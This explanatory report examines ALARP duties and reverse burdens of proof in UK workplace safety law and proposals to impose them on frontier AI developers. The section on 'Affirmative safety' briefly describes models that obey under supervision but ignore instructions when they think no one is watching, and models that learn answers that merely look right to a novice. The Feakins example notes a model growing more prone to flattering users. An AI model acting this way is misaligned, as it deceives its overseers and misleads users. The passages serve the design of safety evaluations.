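# Proposals to Make Frontier AI Developers Prove That Further Risk Reduction Is Not Reasonably Practicable

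## What is an ALARP duty, and what is a reverse burden of proof?

An ALARP duty is a legal duty to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The duty holder, meaning the person or company bound by the duty, must take every available precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A reverse burden of proof makes the accused prove a fact that the prosecution would ordinarily have to disprove. British workplace safety law has both. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and under section 40 an employer on trial has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

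Some writers on AI governance want the duty, the reversed burden, or both to apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several of their proposals rely on a safety case, a document in which a company sets out its reasons and evidence for thinking that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way.

### The test from the coal mines

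The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a case about the death of Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery. He was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The hard fireclay wall had no timber or lining to support it, and a fossilised tree inside it had left a slippery surface that did not bind to the material around it. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a legal advice charity's note on the case, the Coal Mines Act 1911 put the mine owner under an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The owner could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach.

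In 1949 Lord Justice Asquith held in the Court of Appeal that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner had a defence if it could show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. It had to make this assessment before the accident, while choosing its precautions.

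The National Coal Board lost largely because it had the burden of proof and brought no evidence to meet it. *Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd* (Spencer, 2020), a High Court judgment about a delivery worker's fall from a van, quotes all three judges. A mines inspector for the workers' union, who had investigated fatal accidents for 12 years, had given the opinion that only artificial supports in every mine road would make the roads secure. Lord Justice Tucker complained that the court was "left in ignorance" about whether this was practicable, and Lord Justice Singleton found "no evidence at all" that it was not. Because the burden was on the Board, nobody had to show that it could afford the supports.

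Eleven years earlier, in *Coltness Iron Company v Sharp*, the House of Lords had accepted a mine owner's defence under the same Act. An engineer had taken the guard off a machine for a few minutes to check his repair, because he could not watch the gears turn with the guard in place. A passing workman slipped and caught his hand in the gearing. Lord Atkin described the time, trouble and expense of any other protection as "so disproportionate" to such a brief danger. Asquith later interpreted that "so" as "gross".

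Lawyers still argue about the word "grossly". The trial judge in *Walsh* relied on a 2011 opinion by Lord Mance in the Supreme Court and treated the test as a simple balancing exercise. He therefore decided that it would have been disproportionate for the employer to tell its staff to keep the van's tail lift raised while anyone was in the back. Spencer held that the judge should have asked whether the instruction would have been grossly disproportionate. Lord Mance's remarks may still allow defendants to argue for the simple balance, but the regulator applies the stricter test.

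### How the regulator applies it

That regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats "so far as is reasonably practicable" and "as low as reasonably practicable" as the same standard in its guide for new staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*. Statutes generally use the first phrase and risk specialists the second. This is goal-setting regulation, in which the law states the result and leaves the method to the duty holder. The drawback of that flexibility is that inspectors and companies both have to judge what is enough.

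The judgement starts from a presumption that the duty holder will take the precaution. Under an ALARP duty, the duty holder may have to pay for a measure even if its costs exceed its benefits, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify. In HSE's two deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

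HSE can usually decide without such arithmetic by comparing the employer's precautions with recognised good practice, meaning the standards that HSE accepts as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, trade unions and others. If a new technology has no relevant good practice, HSE expects the duty holder to follow existing good practice as far as it goes, then identify what more it could do and do it unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate.

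HSE's guide corrects several misreadings of the duty. Employers do not have to take every precaution anyone can think of, or buy the best equipment on the market whatever the cost. A stricter standard at a few companies does not bind the rest of the industry until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. Some accidents will still happen at workplaces that fully meet the duty. A few British regulations drop the word "reasonably" and require whatever is "practicable", which means the duty holder must do what current knowledge and invention allow, regardless of cost.

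### An invented example

Suppose a plant has a 2 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. A safeguard costing £4 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that each death prevented is valued at £2 million. All these figures are invented.

The safeguard reduces expected deaths from 2 a year (0.002 × 1,000) to 1 (0.001 × 1,000). The expected life saved each year is worth £2 million, but the safeguard costs £4 million, so it fails a plain cost-benefit test.

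An ALARP duty adds a disproportion factor, the number of times that cost may exceed benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. In symbols, the duty holder must adopt the measure unless

C > d × (p₀ − p₁) × N × V

where C is the yearly cost, d the disproportion factor, p₀ and p₁ the yearly chances of the accident before and after, N the number of deaths and V the value of preventing one. With a factor of 3, the right-hand side is £6 million. The safeguard costs less than that, so the plant must install it.

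The answer then depends on the factor, which the law does not specify. According to HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the courts have not authoritatively defined gross disproportion, and HSE has no formula of its own. The guidance does include a rule of thumb from HSE's nuclear safety directorate, based on what HSE told the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. At a factor of 10, the invented plant would have to spend up to £20 million a year. HSE does not accept such a calculation as a company's whole argument, and it advises companies to check whether the result holds when the assumptions change.

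The value of preventing a death is also a convention. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the fullest account of the regulator's reasoning, set it at about £1 million in 2001 prices, and twice that for deaths from cancer. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of anyone's life. A value of £1 million corresponds to an average person paying about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. The document also excludes the duty holder's ability to pay from the costs, so a poor company must meet the same standard as a rich one.

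Definitions of ALARP can easily omit the word "gross". *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), a study of machine-learning models that check X-ray images of welds, defines ALARP as reducing risk until further reduction becomes "disproportionate to benefits gained". Some of the team work at HSE. Their worked example compares inspection methods by expected cost. Applied to the invented plant, a rule of lowest expected cost would reject the safeguard, since the plant would pay £4 million to avoid £2 million of expected harm.

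### The three bands of risk

Weighing cost against risk sets no ceiling on the risk itself. A company could in principle show that every remaining precaution was ruinously expensive and carry on with something extremely dangerous. HSE deals with this through a framework, first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations, that sorts risks into three bands. HSE gives these guideline figures for one person's yearly risk of death:

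| Band | Yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The duty holder must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | The activity may continue while the duty holder keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it |
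| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | HSE does not usually press for more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

A risk is "tolerable" here if society will live with it for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, even if not everyone accepts it. HSE describes the numbers as guidelines to be used with common sense, and remarks that the upper limits rarely matter in practice because most British industries keep risks well below them.

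HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. In 2001 it proposed that, for a single major industrial site, an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the figure might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

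The invented plant fails this criterion even with the safeguard. Its chance of killing 1,000 people would still be 1 in 1,000 a year, five times the limit HSE set for accidents with far fewer deaths. The disproportion factor shows that the plant must install the safeguard, but not that it may operate afterwards.

The 2001 document is now in the National Archives. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it said it had no intention of changing the framework's principles. HSE still relies on those principles, according to its account of its regulatory approach.

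### Burdens and standards of proof

The duty sets out what a company must do, and the burden of proof determines who loses when a court cannot tell whether the company did it. HSE's *Proving the offence*, part of its guide to enforcement, distinguishes two burdens.

The legal burden, also called the persuasive burden, is the obligation to convince the court of a disputed fact. Whoever bears it loses on that fact if the court is still undecided at the end. In a criminal trial the prosecution normally bears it for every element of the offence.

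The evidential burden is only an obligation to produce enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. In English law, for example, an accused person who claims self-defence has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which means that the jury or magistrates must be sure. A defendant who bears a legal burden only has to prove a fact on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not. Claimants in civil cases face the same standard. Section 40 places a legal burden on British employers, which they must meet to this lower standard.

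The invented plant shows how these distinctions can decide a case. Suppose the operator refused the safeguard and is on trial for breach of an ALARP duty. The prosecution's expert testifies that the safeguard would have cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The operator's expert says the cut would be only a tenth as large, which would save 0.1 expected lives a year, worth £200,000. The cost would then be 20 times the benefit, beyond even a disproportion factor of 10. The jury finds the two experts equally believable.

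On the same evidence, the jury must acquit if the prosecution bears the legal burden, because it is not sure that the safeguard was reasonably practicable. It must also acquit if the operator bears only an evidential burden, because the operator's expert has raised the issue and the prosecution has not disproved the expert's claim beyond reasonable doubt. It must convict if the operator bears the legal burden, because evenly balanced evidence does not make the operator's account more likely than not. If the evidence had pointed overwhelmingly one way, the verdict would have been the same in all three cases.

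### Three demands that are easy to confuse

A call for companies to "prove that their systems are safe" can mean quite different things in law.

Taken literally, a duty to prove safety means proving that no serious harm will occur. Hardly any hazardous activity could meet that standard, and British safety law does not impose it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts that nobody can eliminate the risk from an activity entirely without stopping the activity. A workable rule therefore has to specify how safe is safe enough.

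One option is to require a company to prove that the risk is below a fixed limit, such as 1 in 5,000 a year. The company could not use the cost of reducing the risk to justify exceeding the limit, but it would have no reason to spend more once the risk was below it. The difficulty is that the company needs a credible estimate of the total risk.

An ALARP duty with a reverse burden requires the company to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. The proof concerns the precautions the company left out, and it can sometimes be made without a figure for the total risk, for instance where a further measure would plainly cost a great deal and achieve almost nothing. A plant whose risk is 1 in 10 million can fail this test because it left out a cheap alarm. Because a far more dangerous plant can pass, HSE also keeps the upper limit on risk.

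A safety case can argue for any of these conclusions. In some high-hazard industries, HSE requires the safety case to demonstrate that precautions meet the ALARP standard. A law that required a safety case without specifying its conclusion would not settle what the company had to prove.

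## Who has proposed such duties for frontier AI developers?

Since 2022, writers on AI governance have proposed both parts of the British arrangement, but separately. Some want developers to bear the burden of proving either that their models are safe or that the risk is below a fixed limit. Others draw on ALARP or on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, but say little about who would have to prove what in court. A limited search found no text that combines an ALARP duty with a reversed legal burden for AI developers.

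### Calls for companies to prove safety

In 2023, some people on AI safety forums argued that developers should have to produce evidence that their models were safe, and that a government or government-approved body should review it. Researchers were then starting to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. The argument opposed an assumption, held by some of these researchers, that the testers had to find the danger and a developer could release any model in which they found none. Advocates cited the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which expects a drug company to supply the evidence for its own drug. They spoke of proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". One suggested way to meet that standard was for the developer to show that it fully or almost fully understood how the model made its decisions.

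The forum version would impose a much heavier burden than the British rule. It would require a developer to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the whole system is safe, whereas section 40 only requires an employer to show that its account of the precautions it left out is more likely than not to be true. Some sympathetic readers preferred the phrase "burden of evidence", and others thought the rule would amount to a ban.

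The AI Now Institute made the same demand in *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a framework it published in August 2023 with two campaign groups, Accountable Tech and EPIC. The framework has three principles: governments should start by vigorously enforcing existing laws, new rules should be bright lines that are easy to administer, and companies should have to prove at each phase of a system's life that it is not harmful.

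Taken literally, the last principle requires proof of safety, but the framework's own example suggests a weaker requirement. According to PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation*, a news report on the framework, the groups want requirements before deployment similar to those for medicines. The FDA approves drugs with serious side effects when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. A similar regime for AI would need somebody to decide how much harm is acceptable and in return for what benefits, which the principle doesn't specify.

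The preference for bright lines is also hard to reconcile with an ALARP duty. AI Now Institute and its partners complain that industry favours regimes that are "overly complex and hard-to-enforce". An ALARP duty is open to the same complaint because it requires weighing cost against risk in each case.

The usual reason for moving the burden is that developers know more than anyone else about their models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that they gain this knowledge earlier, and that some of it is hard to pass on even where the law requires disclosure. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, makes a similar point in a model bill on product liability for US states. The bill's findings state that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe.

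That reasoning can also support strict liability instead of a reverse burden. In the summary of another model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls proving negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" for victims and proposes strict liability, as for blasting or storing explosives. A strictly liable developer pays for the harm even if it can prove that it took every reasonable precaution, which would be a defence under a reverse burden.

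### Proof that risk is below a limit

*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper by Akash Wasil and others, proposes that a regulator list categories of risk and set an acceptable threshold for each. Developers would then have to show the regulator that their development and deployment practices keep the risks below those thresholds, and a lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough.

The paper offers an illustrative threshold of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, cyberattacks that threaten national security, and widespread loss of control over AI systems. Its illustrative threshold is 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power.

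These figures have no stated time period, so they may not limit the industry's total risk per year. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model, and the industry released 50 such models a year, every developer could comply while the combined risk reached about 1 in 2,000 a year. That is above HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people at a single industrial site.

Most of the paper concerns the evidence that a developer might submit. Some of it is behavioural evidence, which comes from the model's outputs. Sources include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous outputs, and "sandwiching" experiments, in which a novice gives the feedback that trains a model on a task and an expert then examines the result. If the expert finds that the model has learned to give answers that merely look right to the novice, the training method has not reliably prevented deception.

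Cognitive evidence comes from the model's internals. The paper describes a test in which a developer might be given 100 models, an unknown number of which are deceptive. The deceptive models follow instructions under supervision but disregard them when they infer that the evaluator is inattentive. All the models behave identically on the test inputs, so the developer can find the deceptive ones only by examining their internal workings. The testers would repeat the exercise in different settings. A developer could also offer a formal argument by proving a statement that would be evidence of safety if true.

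Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the system, such as a mathematical guarantee that a training process yields models with a certain safety property. The paper adds operational evidence about the company itself. A developer might have to show that its model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) would be hard to steal. Outside assessors might judge its safety culture from site visits and staff interviews, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. The developer might also need an emergency plan that specifies when to alert national security officials and lets the government halt a dangerous experiment.

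Cost may influence where the regulator sets a threshold in this scheme, but not whether a developer has met it. A developer just below the threshold could therefore refuse a cheap and effective safeguard that an ALARP duty would require. A developer above the threshold could not defend itself by arguing that the remaining safeguards cost too much.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cite *Affirmative safety* and recommend the same approach, which they say "shifts the burden from identifying failures post hoc to proving safety". They also want regulators to set the risk thresholds, because companies and the public tolerate different levels of risk. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set them.

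Their thresholds are deliberately cautious. A model that teaches novices about biological or chemical weapons might be tolerable if those novices had almost no chance of obtaining the materials, but nobody can estimate that chance reliably, so they would set the threshold lower. Similarly, if the aim is to avoid a model that can copy itself, the threshold should be several levels of capability below that. In some cases, crossing a threshold would only trigger stricter risk management rather than stop the project.

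Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify neglecting reasonable efforts to avoid them. This is close to HSE's unacceptable band, though HSE allows an activity to continue for exceptional reasons. For risks that have not yet reached the intolerable level, Raman and colleagues ask regulators for guidance on weighing risks against benefits. An ALARP duty would be one way to govern these risks, but it weighs them against the cost of precautions rather than the product's benefits.

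### Carnegie UK and the 1974 Act

Carnegie UK (2022), a charitable foundation, made the proposal closest to the British model. In December 2022 it told a parliamentary inquiry into AI governance that the 1974 Act should be the baseline for regulating AI. The foundation had already drawn on the Act for its proposals on online harm, which the government partly adopted in the Online Safety Bill. It argued that companies that use AI can impose costs on workers, customers and others, and that a statutory duty of care enforced by a regulator returns those costs to the company. Because such a duty concerns outcomes, it can still apply when technology changes. It also stops companies from claiming that AI is too novel for existing rules.

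Carnegie UK pointed out that part of the Act already covered AI. Section 6 places duties on those who design, manufacture, import or supply articles for use at work. In 2018 the government told Parliament that these duties apply to AI and machine learning software, and that the supplier is responsible for developing tests "sufficient to demonstrate that their product is safe". Carnegie UK complained that this had received little attention.

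Section 6 requires suppliers to ensure safety only so far as is reasonably practicable, though the government's answer makes the duty sound absolute. Section 40 covers duties limited to what is reasonably practicable, so a supplier on trial for breaching section 6 would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. If the government was right about software, an ALARP duty with a reverse burden already applies to some AI developers in Britain. But a ministerial answer does not bind a court, and the duty concerns things for use at work. It would not obviously apply when a terrorist uses a chatbot at home to plan an attack, the sort of harm that most concerns writers on frontier AI.

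Neither of Carnegie UK's submissions mentions section 40. The first puts the "onus" on regulated industries, but the word refers to the work of building risk assessment and safety testing into their existing compliance. The second, Carnegie UK (2023), a response to the government's AI white paper, came closer to the legal question. A review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the former government chief scientific adviser, had proposed moving the burden of proof on drones away from their operators. Carnegie UK objected that this was inefficient, because whoever creates a risk should pay to deal with it. It reasoned the same way about AI when it praised section 6 for returning the cost of testing to "the originator of the potential risk".

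The 2023 submission also urged the government to adopt a version of the precautionary principle that British officials had developed after the food and science scares of the 1990s. This version applies when there is good reason to expect harm but scientists cannot yet assess the risk with enough confidence to guide a decision. It often allows an activity to proceed "at risk" while the evidence develops. This is less strict than the forum argument of the same year, under which a model would have stayed off the market until its developer had proved it safe.

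Carnegie UK preferred to leave each industry's existing regulator in charge, with more money and stronger powers to share information, rather than create a new AI regulator. It did not draft a duty specifically for frontier AI developers, and its first submission argued that using the 1974 Act would avoid the need for AI-specific primary legislation.

### ALARP in the literature on frontier AI risk

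Researchers on frontier AI came to ALARP by asking a different question, how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a scheme much like HSE's three bands, with two limits and an ALARP test that applies between them. They trace the framework to the 1974 Act, but HSE did not add the bands until 1988.

They offer this as one option among several. They write that the ALARP test may keep companies working to reduce risk, but that critics have called it vague and said it encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. A regulator could set a different requirement for the middle band, such as a duty to use the best available technology or to notify the company's board.

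Other industries give little guidance on where to put the limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Britain treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in 1 million as acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. Both of the corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter.

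They recommend something more modest than the scheme, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide anything alone. Companies should use the estimates to help set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, and then base day-to-day decisions mainly on those thresholds. The unreliability of the estimates is a problem for any law that sorts models into bands by total risk. It is less of a problem for the ALARP test itself, since a court can sometimes judge whether a particular precaution was worth its cost without knowing the total risk.

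In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") helps with hazards whose severity has no obvious limit. Risk assessment usually combines the probability of a harm with its severity. This breaks down if a model has even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity seems infinite. Under ALARP, they say, a developer could still deploy the model once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction achieved.

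The arithmetic does not support this. If the harm in the formula for the hypothetical plant is infinite, any measure that lowers the probability of that harm at all is required, whatever it costs.

Putting a finite value on the catastrophe helps only a little. If it would kill 8 billion people, and each death prevented is valued at £2 million as before, a measure that cut its probability by one in a million would be worth £16 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £160 billion on that measure. Under HSE's framework, the developer could not argue that it was unable to pay, and only the upper limit on risk would give it a stopping point.

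ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) is more useful here without a cost-benefit calculation. A regulator could instead compare a developer's precautions with recognised good practice, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive usually does. But Feakins and colleagues observe that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

Their other main point is that developers should begin the safety argument before training and continue it until they retire the system. They criticise existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment, when the developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it did not crash in tests.

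What counts as reasonably practicable can depend on when the duty applies. Removing dangerous biology from the training data may cost fairly little before training starts. Afterwards, it may require retraining the model, at a cost that could look grossly disproportionate. If the duty applied only at deployment, a developer could justify not taking the measure by citing costs that its own earlier choices had created.

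Their worked example shows the kind of reasoning a developer would record. The developer finds that a model has learned about chemical and biological weapons from its training data, which is too large to clean completely. It then trains the model on human ratings of its answers. This method is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The "risk owner" may then accept the remaining risks, including that the model has become more likely to flatter its users.

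At that last step, an ALARP duty would also require the developer to explain why it had not cleaned more of the data or restricted access to the model, and what those measures would have cost. Feakins and colleagues leave the decision to accept the remaining risk with the risk owner, and do not discuss who would have to prove in court that the decision was right. The diagram of their sample safety case also starts from a different claim, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which, read literally, would require the developer to prove that the system is safe.

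In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies' practice with established risk management. They list ALARP among the standard criteria for accepting a risk, and find that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. Such thresholds show that harm is possible, but often don't account for how likely or severe it would be. That makes it harder to justify any particular safeguard, or to say how strong it should be. An ALARP test would have the same difficulty, because it compares the cost of a safeguard with the risk it removes.

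In their review, Ziosi and colleagues also note that companies in safety-critical industries often have to demonstrate, before deployment, that they cannot reasonably reduce risks further. Among the works on frontier AI discussed here, this is the closest description of a company proving an ALARP claim. But they present it as background on other industries and expressly propose no solutions. They leave open how to tie criteria for accepting AI risks to actual harms.

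### Narrower uses of the phrase

The statutory phrase "so far as reasonably practicable" has appeared in one British AI bill, but only for biased data and discrimination. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 as a private member's bill, which means it came from an individual member of Parliament rather than the government. Such bills seldom become law. The bill would have required every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to appoint an AI officer, who had to ensure, so far as reasonably practicable, that the business's data was unbiased. One of the bill's general principles used the same phrase about discrimination that AI systems pick up from their input data.

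The officer's broader duty to ensure the "safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory use" of AI had no such limit. Another principle concerned whether the cost of a rule was proportionate to the risk, without the ALARP test's weighting towards safety. The bill did not specify who would have to prove what was practicable.

The test can also apply to companies that use AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues from the gross disproportion test in work safety legislation that an organisation may be obliged to use an AI tool if it outperforms a person and is cost-efficient. The study of weld inspection by Di Francesco and colleagues likewise concerns engineering firms deciding whether to rely on a complex model. In both cases the duty falls on the user, not the developer, and could lead to more use of AI.

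### What it would take to join the two

| Proposal | What the developer would have to show | Who would have to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute and partners | Its systems are not harmful | The company, at every phase |
| *Affirmative safety* | Risks are below the regulator's thresholds | The developer, to the regulator |
| Raman and colleagues | Risks are below the level that regulators call intolerable | The developer, through a safety case |
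| Carnegie UK | It has met its duties under the 1974 Act | Not discussed, but section 40 of the Act would put the burden on the accused |
| Koessler and colleagues | In one option, risks in the middle band are ALARP | No legal burden proposed |
| Feakins and colleagues | It has managed the hazards throughout the system's life, and any remaining risk is ALARP | Not discussed |

A drafter could combine the ALARP duty from the lower half of the table with the burden from the upper half, but "burden" means something different in *Affirmative safety* than in section 40. *Affirmative safety* would require a developer to submit evidence to a regulator, which would decide whether the risk is acceptable. Section 40 applies when a company is on trial, and determines who loses if the court cannot decide. A developer could face either burden without the other. The calls to shift the burden mostly leave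 out what a criminal court would need, such as a defined offence and a standard of proof, and the one standard that advocates have suggested is far stricter than section 40's.

The proposals also differ on how exact the law should be. AI Now and its partners want bright-line rules. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into hard standards, because British safety cases grew out of goal-setting regulation, which relies on flexibility. An ALARP duty with a reverse burden would put the burden of proof on developers, as AI Now wants, but through the kind of flexible rule it distrusts.

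## How does the reverse burden in UK workplace safety law work?

Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure the health and safety of their employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires employers, with the same limit, to run their business in a way that does not expose other people to health or safety risks. Breach of either duty is a crime under section 33. A version of the Act for frontier AI developers would mostly need a duty like the one in section 3, because the people at risk would be customers and the general public.

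Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), anyone on trial for breaching a duty limited to what is practicable or reasonably practicable must prove that doing more to meet the duty would have gone beyond that limit. If the duty is to use "the best practicable means", the accused must prove that no better practicable means existed than the one used.

Section 40 does not apply to duties worded in other ways. For example, section 7 requires employees to take "reasonable care", and HSE explains in its enforcement guide that the prosecution must prove that they did not.

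### What each side has to prove

| Question in a section 2 or 3 trial | Who must prove it | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant owe a duty to the people concerned? | The prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Did it fail to ensure their safety, or expose them to a material risk? | The prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Was it not reasonably practicable to do more? | The defendant | More likely than not |

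The leading case on what the prosecution must prove is *R v Chargot*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in December 2008. According to a note on the case by the law firm CMS, Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a construction site in 2003 when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established its precise cause, though they found various shortcomings at the site.

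Lord Hope rejected the defence's argument that the prosecution had to identify and prove the particular acts or omissions that broke the law. Sections 2 and 3 prescribe a result and let the employer choose how to achieve it, so the prosecution only has to prove that the employer did not achieve it. When a worker has been hurt, the injury is usually enough initial proof, since it would not have happened in a safe workplace.

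Lord Hope said that if nobody has been hurt, the prosecution must also identify the particular risk and prove in what respects the employer breached its duty. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (T/A Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a digest for criminal solicitors, points out that the defendant is entitled to fair notice of the allegations in every case. Sections 4 to 6 list more specific measures, so the prosecution has to identify which of them the defendant failed to take. The government said in 2018 that section 6, the duty on suppliers, applied to AI software.

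A case about an electric gate shows how little the prosecution may need to prove after a death. A nine-year-old boy leaned through a 160 mm gap beside the closed gate and pressed the exit button on the back of the pillar. The gate opened, narrowing the gap to about 110 mm and crushing him. The trial judge stopped the case against the company that had installed the electronics because he thought the prosecution had not shown that the risk was foreseeable or that the company's conduct was connected to the accident.

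In *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), the Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution to resume. The prosecution had to prove that the company exposed people to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful. It did not have to prove that the company caused the accident, or that anyone could have foreseen the risk. A gap wide enough for a child to reach the button was enough evidence to go to a jury. The prosecution could make its initial case even though an industry witness had testified that installers commonly put the button there, and HSE's own specialist agreed that no standard prohibited it.

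The risk must still be real rather than hypothetical. *In court analysis clearing the risk hurdle* (Bridges, 2008) describes how the Court of Appeal quashed a headmaster's conviction on this ground. A three-year-old pupil had jumped from playground steps, injured his head, caught MRSA in hospital and died. It was relevant that children had used the steps day after day without an accident, and that steps are an ordinary part of life. *Sweet tangerine* (Solicitors Journal, 2011) discusses a 2011 case about a confectionery company, in which the same court returned to the subject. Whether anyone could have foreseen the danger can help to show whether a material risk existed, but the prosecution need not show that anyone could have foreseen how the accident would happen.

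In practice, prosecutors do more than this minimum. HSE advises them to present evidence of the precautions the defendant could reasonably have taken, because they may not be able to do so after closing their case. Lawyers call this "advance rebuttal". A jury will therefore often hear evidence from both sides about what was practicable. The prosecution's evidence is also useful at sentencing, when the court may consider how far the defendant fell below the standard.

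### Evidence that the accident was unlikely

The Court of Appeal decided in *R v HTM* in 2006 that a defendant can try to prove that an accident was not foreseeable, although the prosecution does not have to prove that it was. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* describes how two employees of HTM, a traffic management company, died when equipment they were moving touched high-voltage overhead cables. HTM wanted to tell the jury that it had trained and instructed them properly, and that it could not have foreseen what they did.

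The court rejected HSE's argument that this evidence was irrelevant, because the *Edwards* test compares a risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, and the size of a risk depends partly on how likely it is. An employer can therefore use evidence that an accident was improbable to argue that further precautions would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

HSE also relied on a 1999 regulation that prevents employers from using an employee's fault as a defence. The court held that the regulation did not apply, because "so far as is reasonably practicable" is part of the definition of the duty and not a defence to breaching it. This reading helped HTM, but it also strengthens a human-rights objection to section 40, because the accused has to disprove part of the offence.

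When the case reached trial in 2008, according to Bridges, the judge considered in stages whether there was an appreciable risk, how likely it was, what existing precautions did about it, and how effective and costly further precautions would have been. CMS expected the ruling to change the result in only a few cases, because HSE can usually show that management failings came before the employee's mistake.

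### The human-rights dispute

Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights presumes a person innocent until proved guilty. Since the Human Rights Act 1998 made Convention rights enforceable in British courts, defendants have argued that section 40 violates this presumption and that judges should "read it down", meaning interpret it narrowly, so that it imposes only an evidential burden. (The European Commission later attacked the "reasonably practicable" limit itself, for the opposite reason that it was too kind to employers.)

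The argument succeeded in a Crown Court in May 2002, when Klockner Moeller was prosecuted under section 6. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* quotes Judge Robertshaw's reasons. He thought that failing to take reasonably practicable steps was the "very essence and substance" of the offence. If the company had to disprove that failure, the prosecution would have to prove only formal and uncontroversial matters. The prosecution had already detailed the steps it thought the company should have taken, so he saw no injustice in making it prove them. He found no "pressing social need" to reverse the normal rule, and ruled that the company's burden was only evidential.

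The ruling lasted about seven months, until the Court of Appeal decided *R v Davies* in December 2002. The case arose from a death at a plant-hire firm. David Davies had asked an employee to bring a JCB digger to the workshop. The employee reversed it with a restricted view and crushed a subcontractor against a truck. Davies argued that his shouted instruction and the digger's flashing lights should have warned the subcontractor. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove that he could not reasonably have done more, and the jury convicted him. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* gives his fine as £15,000, with prosecution costs of about £22,500.

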